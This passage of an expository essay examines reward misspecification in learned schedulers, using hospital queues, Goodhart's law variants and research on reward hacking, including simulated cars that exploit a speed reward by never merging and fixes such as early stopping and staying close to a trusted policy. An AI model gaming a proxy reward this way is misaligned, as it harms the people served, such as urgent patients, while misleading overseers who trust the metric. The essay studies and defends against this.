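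It doesn't follow that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the reward weights it below its true value, though they also claim this. If the reward in the example gave the measured quality only 80% of its true weight, that quality would still get 76% of the effort, because the reward underweights the unmeasured one even more.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, and scheduling has examples of each.

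| Type | Mechanism | Example from scheduling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score | Keeping the best of ten traffic controllers after noisy runs |
| Extremal | The system moves to conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal | The triage-weighted reward in an emergency department too busy to see everyone |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without affecting the goal | Giving computing tasks very short turns so that fewer count as "not started" |
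| Adversarial | Another party with its own goals responds to the measure | Trusts improperly altering their waiting lists |

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be good on average, but not as good as their height suggests. Extremal failure is more worrying, because the system can start to behave very differently with little warning.

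The same act can be a different type of failure depending on who does it. If the health department had deleted valid entries from the waiting list itself, the failure would have been causal. When a trust deletes them to meet the department's target, Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a cobra effect, a form of adversarial failure. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes.

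A reward that leaves out urgency is an example of what has been called an ignored additional cause: the goal depends on several factors, but the measure tracks only some of them. If the other factors vary like ordinary noise, the measure is just less accurate. In a schedule they don't, because the program decides who waits and can often shorten the queue only by choosing a worse order.

Leaving a term out of a reward is a different fault from breaking the reward's correlation with good care, although one can lead to the other. A count of queue length omits urgency whether or not anyone optimises it, but its correlation with good care breaks only when a program gains control of the order in which patients are seen. The correlation can also break when no term is missing. For example, if the NHS list were weighted by urgency, a trust could still reduce the total by deleting a valid entry.

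El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails, where rare errors can be very large, favouring harm. This suggests particular caution in settings such as emergency departments, where making the wrong patient wait an hour is usually harmless but occasionally fatal.

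### Two schedules in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for a risky proxy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true goal ranks the other way. In symbols, with $J$ for a policy's expected return, policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

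The clinic example, with urgent patient A and routine patients B and C, contains such a pair. Suppose each minute A waits does ten times as much harm as each minute B or C waits.

| Order | Return from the count | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, C, A | −60 | −420 |
| A, B, C | −140 | −140 |

Leaving something out doesn't always make a proxy reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is safe, because cleaning a higher-scoring set of rooms is never worse overall. A reward for cleaning only one room, such as the attic, is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two is better. In this example, an omission is harmless if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room.

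Most schedulers have far more policies available, including ones that choose partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must rank all these policies exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. The same result holds for just the policies that score close to the maximum.

The result is less surprising given that a one-minute delay can make the count favour seeing the urgent patient last. With three 30-minute examinations, the waits total 90 minutes whether the urgent patient goes first or last, so the count ranks the two orders equally. If the program puts the urgent patient first but starts the day one minute late, the waits total 93 minutes. The count ranks this schedule below one that starts on time with the urgent patient last, even though the urgent patient waits one minute instead of 60.

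With a finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the goal and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. If there are only two policies, a proxy can only rank them as the goal does, reverse them or tie them, so there is no useful alternative to the goal's ranking. The corrected theorem requires that the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, it may not be queue length.

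The same paper proves a similar impossibility for imperfect models of the environment, but it gives no matching guarantee for finite lists. The impossibility result matters here because most of these learned schedulers were trained in simulators, and a program can also exploit a simulator's errors.

A hackable reward does not guarantee failure. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no training run would ever reach. Experiments are needed to show whether programs find the harmful policies.

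### The cars that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. In one setting, human-like drivers fill a highway, and an RL program controls the acceleration of automated cars, some of which must merge from a slip road. The goal was a short average commute with little acceleration and braking, but the reward used average speed instead of commute time.

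Smaller networks learned to merge the automated cars into the highway traffic, which slowed it slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars before they could merge. This raised the average speed, because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but it also lengthened the average commute, because people in the stopped cars weren't getting anywhere.

Some invented numbers show how average speed and commute time can both rise. Suppose 20 highway cars slow from 20 to 18 metres per second to let in one car travelling at 15. The average speed of the 21 cars is 17.9. If the merging car stops instead, the others keep driving at 20 and the average is 19.0. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its commute keeps getting longer.

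Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of those five the change came abruptly as networks got larger. So a test of a small network may not show how a larger one trained on the same reward would behave. This is a reason for caution about the heart-scan program, which only tied with a simple hand-written rule. A better optimiser might raise the same reward in ways the designers would like less.

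Pan and colleagues sort their flawed rewards into three kinds, which also apply well to queues. A reward can give the right considerations the wrong weights, as when a minute of waiting counts the same for an urgent case as for a routine one. It can measure a different quantity from the intended one, such as speed instead of commute time. Or it can cover too little of the process, much as the NHS inpatient list left out the wait for a first clinic appointment.

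Pan and colleagues found that reward and goal often stayed positively correlated even where training on the reward did harm, so a positive correlation is weak reassurance. Detecting the bad policies by their behaviour was also difficult. Pan and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and computed an anomaly score. In the speed-reward version of the merging task, the best of three detectors gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, while the worst did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

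### Stopping before the damage starts

More optimisation can turn a useful reward into a harmful one, so an obvious response is to optimise less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so one can plot each policy as a point and each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest. If the arrows for the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart, training on the proxy improves both returns at first. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible policies. Further training moves it along that edge, which may lower the return on the goal.

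In a clinic, a program might start by filling the machine's idle time, which shortens the queue and helps both urgent and routine patients. Once the machine is never idle, the program can shorten the queue further only by changing the order of patients, and urgent patients with long examinations begin to wait longer.

Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments. They blended random pairs of rewards to make proxies at varying distances from the goal. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This shows that the pattern is common, but not how often it would occur with carefully designed rewards.

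The stopping rule needs an upper limit, $\theta$ (theta), on the angle between proxy and goal. Training stops when the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times the fastest possible rate. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops training as soon as continuing might give a worse result for any goal within the angle.

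The stopping rule also depends on getting the angle right. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating the angle requires some way of judging the real goal, such as expert assessment. For a hospital scheduler, someone would have to judge how much harm the waits did, which the queue count leaves out.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

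In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) judge a proxy against an existing policy that is trusted. They require the proxy to correlate with the goal in the situations that policy encounters, and they define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that achieves the goal less well than the trusted policy did. To prevent this, they penalise moving away from the trusted policy.

They tested it on the merging task and two other settings from Pan and colleagues, in which a program manages pandemic restrictions or doses insulin. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. The third row shows the best result among the penalties they tried.

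| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, training on the proxy alone gave results about 25 times worse than the trusted policy's. Penalising departures from that policy avoided this and achieved 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 21%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true return. A designer who has only the proxy can't do this, so would probably get worse results.

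The best penalties compare how often each policy ends up in each situation, not just which actions it chooses. Giving slightly less insulin every time looks like a small change in actions, but it leads to very different blood sugar levels. Similarly, if a scheduler moves urgent patients back one place at every decision, the small changes add up to a large one by the end of the day.

A formula shows what closeness guarantees. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and goal under the trusted policy, $P$ the improvement in the proxy over that policy, and $G$ the improvement in the goal, both measured in standard deviations. Then

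$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the trusted one. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2, the goal must improve by at least 0.19. With a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the goal may have got worse. The formula offers no promise about situations that never arise under the trusted policy.

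The remedy can fail for schedulers if the state contains only counts. A policy that takes routine patients first can then look identical to one that takes urgent patients first, because both leave the same number of people in the room. The penalty would be zero and the urgent patients would be no safer. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and the action.

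Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with a $\chi^2$ of 2, their bound is 0.20, close to the earlier 0.19, but they report consistently better worst-case returns than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One version lets designers list features that might matter and shows which of them the worst-case reward depends on. A hospital could list urgent patients' waits, though it would first have to record them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy itself and proves that optimising the repaired reward will do at least as well on the true goal as the trusted policy.

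### When a count is good enough

These precautions aren't worth much trouble if shortening the queue rarely conflicts with the goal. The simplest case is when there is spare capacity. If every patient can go straight in, no one has to wait for anyone else, so the shared limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no effect. The heart-scan laboratory often had spare capacity. But the capacity has to be available when and where people are waiting, because a clinic that is half empty over the whole day can still be overloaded at nine in the morning.

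A count also works well when the cases are similar. If examinations take about equally long, postponing an urgent patient does not increase the reward. If the patients are also about equally urgent, and the tenth minute of waiting does about as much harm as the first, total waiting is close to the real goal. A count can work even when cases differ widely, provided that the urgent ones are also the short ones, because favouring short cases then favours urgent patients.

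Where harm grows with the length of the wait, a reward based on queue length can miss harm even when cases are similar, because the count ignores how the waiting is spread among patients. A fixed rule that always takes the longest-waiting person in a class solves much of this problem, since the program then decides only which class to serve and when. In a clinic with one class and equal examinations, the only decision left is whether to start the next examination promptly, and any delay raises both the count and any sensible measure of harm. With several classes, the program can still neglect a whole class, and the rule doesn't help an urgent patient in a class of mostly routine ones.

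Average performance is a poor way to check whether these conditions hold. Suppose a new policy makes one urgent patient in 50 wait an extra hour and saves the other 49 two minutes each. The average wait falls by about 46 seconds, so by that measure the policy is an improvement.

A day-to-day correlation between average waits and urgent patients' waits doesn't show whether a policy neglects urgent patients. Everyone waits longer on days with more arrivals, so the two will correlate even under a policy that always takes urgent patients last. To detect the neglect, one would have to run two policies on the same arrivals and compare urgent patients' waits separately.

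## The fixes compared

Researchers have tried to correct the queue-length reward with weights, rising penalties, time limits and priority rules. These fixes address different problems, as a test on the one-machine clinic shows. Urgent patient A needs the machine for 60 minutes, and routine patients B and C need it for 20 minutes each. The table shows how many points each of five rewards would subtract for each order of patients, with the lowest in bold.

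| Reward | B, C, A | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | **60** | 100 | 140 |
| Squared waits | **2,000** | 6,800 | 10,000 |
| Count, with A's minutes weighted by 4 | 180 | 160 | **140** |
| Squared waits, with A's weighted by 7 | 11,600 | **9,200** | 10,000 |
| Count, plus 100 points if A waits over 30 minutes | 160 | **100** | 140 |

Squaring the waits still puts A last, just as the count does. If A goes first, B and C wait 60 and 80 minutes, both longer than the 40 minutes A waits at the back. Squaring addresses long waits but doesn't account for who is urgent.

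### Weights and the cμ rule

As the first example showed, A goes first only if the weight $w$ on each minute of its wait is more than 3. When $w$ is exactly 3, all three orders total 140 points, so no fixed weight makes B, A, C the single best order.

Queueing theorists call the general principle the $c\mu$ rule. Here $c$ is the penalty for one minute's delay, and $\mu$ (mu) is the rate at which the server completes jobs of that kind, which is 1 divided by their average service time. The server always takes the job with the highest $c\mu$. This product is $w/60$ for A and $1/20$ for B, so the two are equal at the threshold $w = 3$.

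*Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) explains that the rule gives the lowest total cost for a fixed set of jobs like A, B and C. When jobs keep arriving, the usual conditions are stricter. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) lists them as one server that can interrupt jobs, random arrivals, exponentially distributed service times, and a constant cost per minute for each class.

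A weight above 3 also prevents the starvation described at the start, because leaving A in the queue then lowers the reward more each minute than making three routine patients wait in A's place.

Someone has to choose the weight, and that choice determines who waits. They could base it on De Jong's estimates of lost health. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* covers the case where the scheduler has to learn the holding costs as it runs, but a hospital could use this approach only if it measured the harm from waiting.

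Weights also depend on accurate triage. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the cμ rule to classes that a model predicts, sometimes wrongly. It averages the weight on delay over the true classes within each predicted class. Suppose a minute of waiting counts ten times as much for a truly urgent patient as for any other, but staff overuse the label, and only one in five patients labeled "urgent" is urgent. The average weight is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. That is below 3, so a patient with this label and a 60-minute examination should go after B and C. Doctors who exaggerate urgency to get their own patients seen sooner make the label less useful for patients who are truly urgent.

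### Costs that grow with waiting

In 1995 Van Mieghem generalised the cμ rule to costs that rise with time, which a fixed weight does not account for. The generalised rule multiplies $\mu$ by the cost of a job's next minute of waiting, given how long it has already waited. Atar and Saha (2015), in *Optimality of the generalized cμ rule in the moderate deviation regime*, describe it as a localised version of the original rule.

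Penalties that grow faster as waits lengthen allow a compromise that fixed weights do not. With squared waits and a weight on A between 5 and 9, the best order is B, A, C, which puts A ahead of C but keeps B's short examination first.

Van Mieghem proved that the generalised rule is optimal only in a limit where the system is very large and almost fully loaded. Outside that limit, it can act too late. Li and colleagues give the example of jobs that carry no penalty for waiting until a deadline and a large penalty afterwards. Suppose A has such a deadline at 30 minutes. At the start, and again at minute 20, another minute of waiting adds no penalty for A, so the rule selects B and then C. A's examination starts at minute 40, ten minutes late.

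Li and colleagues therefore score each job by its expected cost some time ahead,

$$W_i(t) = \mu_i\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c_i(t+X)\bigr]$$

where $t$ is the time the job has been in the system, $c_i$ is its cost per minute at a given age, and $X$ is a random time with an average of $1/(\mu_i - \lambda_i)$. Here $\lambda_i$ is the arrival rate of that class. If urgent examinations average an hour and an urgent patient arrives every two hours, the rule uses costs two hours ahead on average. If four arrive every five hours, the average is five hours ahead. A busier clinic has to start earlier, because more urgent patients are about to compete for the machine.

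Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *LookAhead* that this formula is optimal for one server and two classes, one with a rising cost and the other with a constant cost. The proof covers only rules that score each job by its own class and age and never lower its score as it waits, so a more complicated policy might do better. In one of their simulations, the generalised cμ rule cost over 20% more than the new one at high load. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, with a linear cost for one class and a quadratic cost for the other, the difference was negligible. The extra mathematics seems most worthwhile when costs jump, as they do at a deadline.

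### A lift controller trained on squared waits

RL researchers were already using squared waits in the 1990s. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto trained agents to run four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building during the afternoon rush to the lobby. They wanted to minimise squared waits because this keeps waits low while encouraging fair service. Each lift had its own agent, which mostly decided whether to stop at the next floor or pass it. The agent's inputs included the time since someone had pressed each call button.

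At every moment, the reward subtracted the square of each waiting person's wait so far. Without discounting, these penalties add up to a third of the cube of each person's final wait, so the reward penalized long waits even more heavily than the stated objective did. The traffic-light reward of Raeis and Leon-Garcia avoids this mismatch by penalizing only the increase in each squared wait.

Training covered 60,000 simulated hours and took four days on a 1990s workstation. The table compares two hand-written controllers, SECTOR and FIM, with the version of the program that gave each lift its own neural network. SECTOR resembles the controllers in many real buildings, and FIM searches through possible assignments of lifts to calls. Crites and Barto trained the program on downward traffic alone, then tested it with upward passengers as well.

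| Upward passengers per minute | Controller | Average wait (seconds) | Average squared wait | Waits over 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Learned | 14.7 | 313 | 0.07% |
| 0 | FIM | 16.0 | 359 | 0.11% |
| 0 | SECTOR | 21.4 | 674 | 1.12% |
| 2 | Learned | 16.9 | 468 | 1.40% |
| 2 | FIM | 17.9 | 476 | 0.50% |
| 2 | SECTOR | 27.3 | 1,252 | 9.24% |
| 4 | Learned | 18.8 | 593 | 2.40% |
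| 4 | FIM | 20.8 | 685 | 3.10% |
| 4 | SECTOR | 30.3 | 1,643 | 13.50% |

In traffic like the traffic it was trained on, the program did better than both rules on every measure. With two upward passengers a minute, it still had the lowest average squared wait, but nearly three times as many people waited over a minute as under FIM. A sum of squares can be low because many waits are moderately short, not only because few are long, so the long waits need to be reported separately.

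Squaring waits can also make learning harder. A ten-minute wait carries a hundred times the penalty of a one-minute wait, so a few patients' long waits can dominate a training signal that random arrivals already make noisy.

### A limit on how long A may wait

A clinic may find it easier to agree that A should wait no more than 30 minutes than to agree on how much each minute of A's waiting should count. Constrained RL maximises the return subject to such a limit. The order B, A, C has the least total waiting of those that meet the limit. Any limit from 20 minutes to just under 40 leads to the same order, and a shorter limit puts A first.

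A common way to train such a program is to penalize it for breaking the condition. The size of the penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier. In the clinic, B, C, A loses 60 points plus the penalty and B, A, C loses 100, so the penalty has to exceed 40 for the program to prefer B, A, C. The threshold would be different with other patients in the queue, so designers have to find a suitable value by experiment or adjust it during training.

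Raeis, Tizghadam and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *Queue-Learning*, built a reward of this kind for a chain of three services. About one customer arrives per time unit, customers go through in order of arrival, and the program sets how fast the servers work. The aim was to use as little service capacity as possible while having at most 10% of customers take longer than 10 time units.

With a multiplier of 14, a customer who gets through in time adds 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 points and a late one subtracts 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. The gains and losses cancel when 10% of customers are late. The program divides the sum by the average number of arrivals per step, then subtracts the total speed of the servers. Raeis and colleagues trained the program with multipliers from 8 to 16 and chose about 14, which met the limit with the least capacity. In tests, a controller that reset the speeds every 15 time units kept the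 share of late customers close to 10%. Controllers that acted less often let the share fluctuate more.

The reward also counts customers who have passed the limit and are still in the system, so the program can't avoid the penalty by leaving them there, as it could if the reward were calculated only when a patient was picked. But all customers have the same limit, and the program receives only queue lengths. Queue lengths are enough for setting speeds in a first-come, first-served system, while a program that had to choose between A and C at minute 20 would need to know who was urgent.

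Limits cause trouble when no schedule can meet them. Suppose a second urgent patient, A2, arrives along with the others and also needs 60 minutes. At most one of the two urgent patients can start within half an hour. If each breach adds a 100-point penalty to the queue-length count, the reward is highest for the order B, A, C, A2, with 200 minutes of total waiting and one breach. A2 waits 100 minutes, behind a routine patient, because once the breach is unavoidable, A2 counts the same as an ordinary patient with a long examination. A penalty that keeps rising after the limit, like the one in the Sint Maartenskliniek model, reduces this problem.

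Limits on average waits are easier to meet but protect less against long individual waits. *Delay and Power-Optimal Control in Multi-Class Queueing Systems* (2011) gives a version of the cμ rule that keeps the average delay of each class within a limit, without knowing arrival rates or service times in advance. An urgent class could meet a 30-minute limit on its average wait with nine waits of 20 minutes and one of two hours.

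### Priority that accumulates

In an accumulating priority queue, patients earn points while they wait, and urgent patients earn them faster. Whenever the server is free, it takes the patient with the most points. If urgent patient A earns three points a minute and a routine patient who came half an hour earlier earns one, A catches up after 15 minutes, when both have 45, and then moves ahead. Kleinrock first proposed the rule. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) cites studies in which doctors in some emergency departments seem to do something similar.

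A, B and C arrive together with no credit, so the rule does not determine who goes first. If staff settle the tie by urgency, the order is A, B, C. If B happens to go first, A has more credit than C at minute 20 and goes next. Earning credit even slightly faster than C is enough to put A next, because the rule does not account for how long examinations take. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found that accumulating priority never did better than their own rule and often did much worse.

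The rule keeps routine patients from waiting indefinitely, but it makes urgent patients wait longer. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (Bilodeau and Stanford, 2020) uses a conservation law that quantifies this trade-off. If service times have the same distribution in every class and the server never idles while anyone waits, the average waits of the classes, weighted by their shares of the work, always add up to the same total. If routine patients account for 80% of the work, cutting their average wait by 5 minutes adds 20 minutes to the average wait for urgent patients.

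Near full capacity, urgent patients lose nearly all their protection. Oz and colleagues consider three classes of about equal size that earn credit at rates of 3, 2 and 1, with the server busy 99.9% of the time. Their formulas give the following average times in the system, in multiples of the average service time.

| Rule | Most urgent | Middle | Least urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulating priority | About 550 | About 820 | About 1,630 |
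| Strict priority | 2.5 | 5.5 | About 3,000 |

Lee and Lee's rule, which multiplies acuity by waiting time, is equivalent to accumulating priority, and it failed in the same way once their emergency department was overloaded. Oz and colleagues suggest that during overload, all other classes should get strict priority over the lowest class while still accumulating credit among themselves. The growing delays then fall on the lowest class. I doubt any rule can avoid a choice about who waits longer when more patients arrive than the staff can treat.

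### Individual waits in the state

Fixes that depend on how long someone has waited need waiting times in the state as well as in the reward. Sun and colleagues worry that this makes training harder, and their concern has a basis in theory. Li and colleagues point out that a complete description of the state would list the age of every job, and that list has no maximum length.

They also found a way around this. If the scheduler serves each class in order of arrival and jobs arrive at random at a steady rate, the age of the oldest job in each class is enough, because the ages of the others follow a known distribution. For the heart-scan program, that would mean six more inputs, one for each group of patients. Its patients come by appointment, so the theory does not apply exactly, but the program already receives the number of patients in each group, which helps make up for this.

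Crites and Barto tried much the same shortcut in the reward. A real lift system can record when someone presses the button, but not when other people join the queue. They compared a reward that used arrivals estimated from recent traffic with one based on the true waits, which were available in the simulator. The estimate gave somewhat better results, presumably because the program was learning averages anyway. So a designer may not need a record of every wait, though a hospital does if it wants to enforce a waiting limit for each urgent patient.

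### When delay makes treatment longer

The cμ rule assumes that waiting does not change how much treatment a patient needs. Hospital studies have found that delays can lengthen stays in intensive care and rehabilitation, by amounts that vary between patients. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian, 2025) studies how these effects change the best order for treating patients.

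Suppose A's examination grows by one minute for each minute A waits, while B's and C's stay the same. In the order B, C, A, A's examination now takes 100 minutes, and the machine is free at minute 140 instead of 100. B and C wait no longer than before, because A goes last. But if three more routine patients arrive at minute 100, each waits an extra 40 minutes. Those 120 minutes, added to the 60 that A, B and C wait, make 180. The order A, B, C still totals 140 minutes and causes no such delay, so seeing A first is now better even by the plain count.

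Browne and Yechiali showed in 1990 that a fixed set of jobs whose service times grow steadily finishes soonest when the jobs run in increasing order of initial service time divided by growth rate. A's ratio is 60, while B's and C's are infinite because their service times do not grow, so A goes first.

With continuing arrivals, long queues can sustain themselves because they make treatments longer, which makes the queues longer still. Dong and colleagues found that such a system can settle into either a state with little waiting or one with long queues. A scheduler may have to accept higher costs now to avoid the state with long queues. The researchers compared simple rules with the exact optimum in a system with two classes and four servers. When even the slowest treatment left enough capacity, the cμ rule was almost optimal. When the slowest treatment would have overloaded the system by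 half, the rule's cost was on average 24% above the optimum. With very unequal arrival rates, the gap reached 66%. A policy trained by approximate dynamic programming stayed within about 4% of the optimum in these tests.

They also simulated admissions to 79 rehabilitation beds at a Canadian hospital. Each day of waiting, up to nine, added about 2.2 days to the stay of neurological and musculoskeletal patients and 1.0 day to that of general medical patients. At the study's arrival rates, the hospital needs about 61 beds if nobody waits and more than 100 if everyone waits nine days. First come, first served led to an average wait of 11 days. The learned policy nearly always admitted neurological and musculoskeletal patients first, and it almost eliminated waiting for both groups. Admitting those patients sooner shortened their stays, which freed enough beds to more than make up for the general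 medical patients' lower priority.

Dong and colleagues' objective was a queue count with a fixed weight for each patient class, plus a penalty for turning patients away. A count can therefore capture the harm when delay lengthens treatment, provided the simulator includes that effect and discounting does not give the later queues too little weight. The heart-scan simulator omits the effect, and adding it would require an estimate of how much each day of delay lengthens treatment. This effect is hard to separate from that of illness itself, because sicker patients may wait longer.

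### Testing the reward before training

Designers can check much of this without training an agent. They can write down pairs of short schedules, ask clinicians which of each pair is better, and calculate the return for both. If the schedule clinicians consider worse has the higher return, the reward has the fault that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable proxy, and the designers know which schedules reveal it.

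Suppose clinicians rank B-A-C first, A-B-C second and B-C-A third. The count and the squared waits each rank only one of the three pairs correctly. The weight of 4 ranks two correctly, and the weighted squares and the 30-minute limit each rank all three correctly. If the penalty for breaking the limit were 50 points instead of 100, B-A-C would still score highest, but B-C-A would outscore A-B-C. The program could then make the wrong choice when B-A-C was unavailable.

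Further pairs of schedules can distinguish between the two rewards that passed. In one example, A is scheduled with four routine patients whose examinations take 20 minutes each. A waits 40 minutes in the schedule where A goes third and 80 minutes in the one where A goes last, and both waits exceed the limit.

| Reward | A third | A last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count, plus 100 points if A waits over 30 minutes | 380 | 300 |
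| Squared waits, with A's weighted by 7 | 36,000 | 50,400 |

The limit favours the 80-minute wait, because the penalty stops growing at minute 30. Most clinicians would presumably disagree. Other useful comparisons involve a patient who is still waiting when the simulation ends, two urgent patients who cannot both be seen on time, and a long wait for one person against short waits for many. The calculation should use the same discount factor and time steps as the training, since changing either can reverse a ranking. A reward that passes such a test can still be unsafe, because a program may find schedules that nobody thought to compare.

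After training, designers should report waits separately for each level of urgency, giving the 95th percentile and the maximum as well as the average. Raeis and colleagues warn that the total reward can be hard to interpret or even misleading. The figures should also include patients still untreated when the run ends, counting their waits up to that point. Urgency levels with few patients need long simulations, because a clinic with two urgent patients a day sees only about 60 a month, and just three of those lie above the 95th percentile.

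Gurushankar and colleagues ran each policy on the same ten simulated arrival sequences and reported its cost divided by the cost of their own policy. A hospital could similarly divide urgent patients' waits under each policy by their waits under its current rule.
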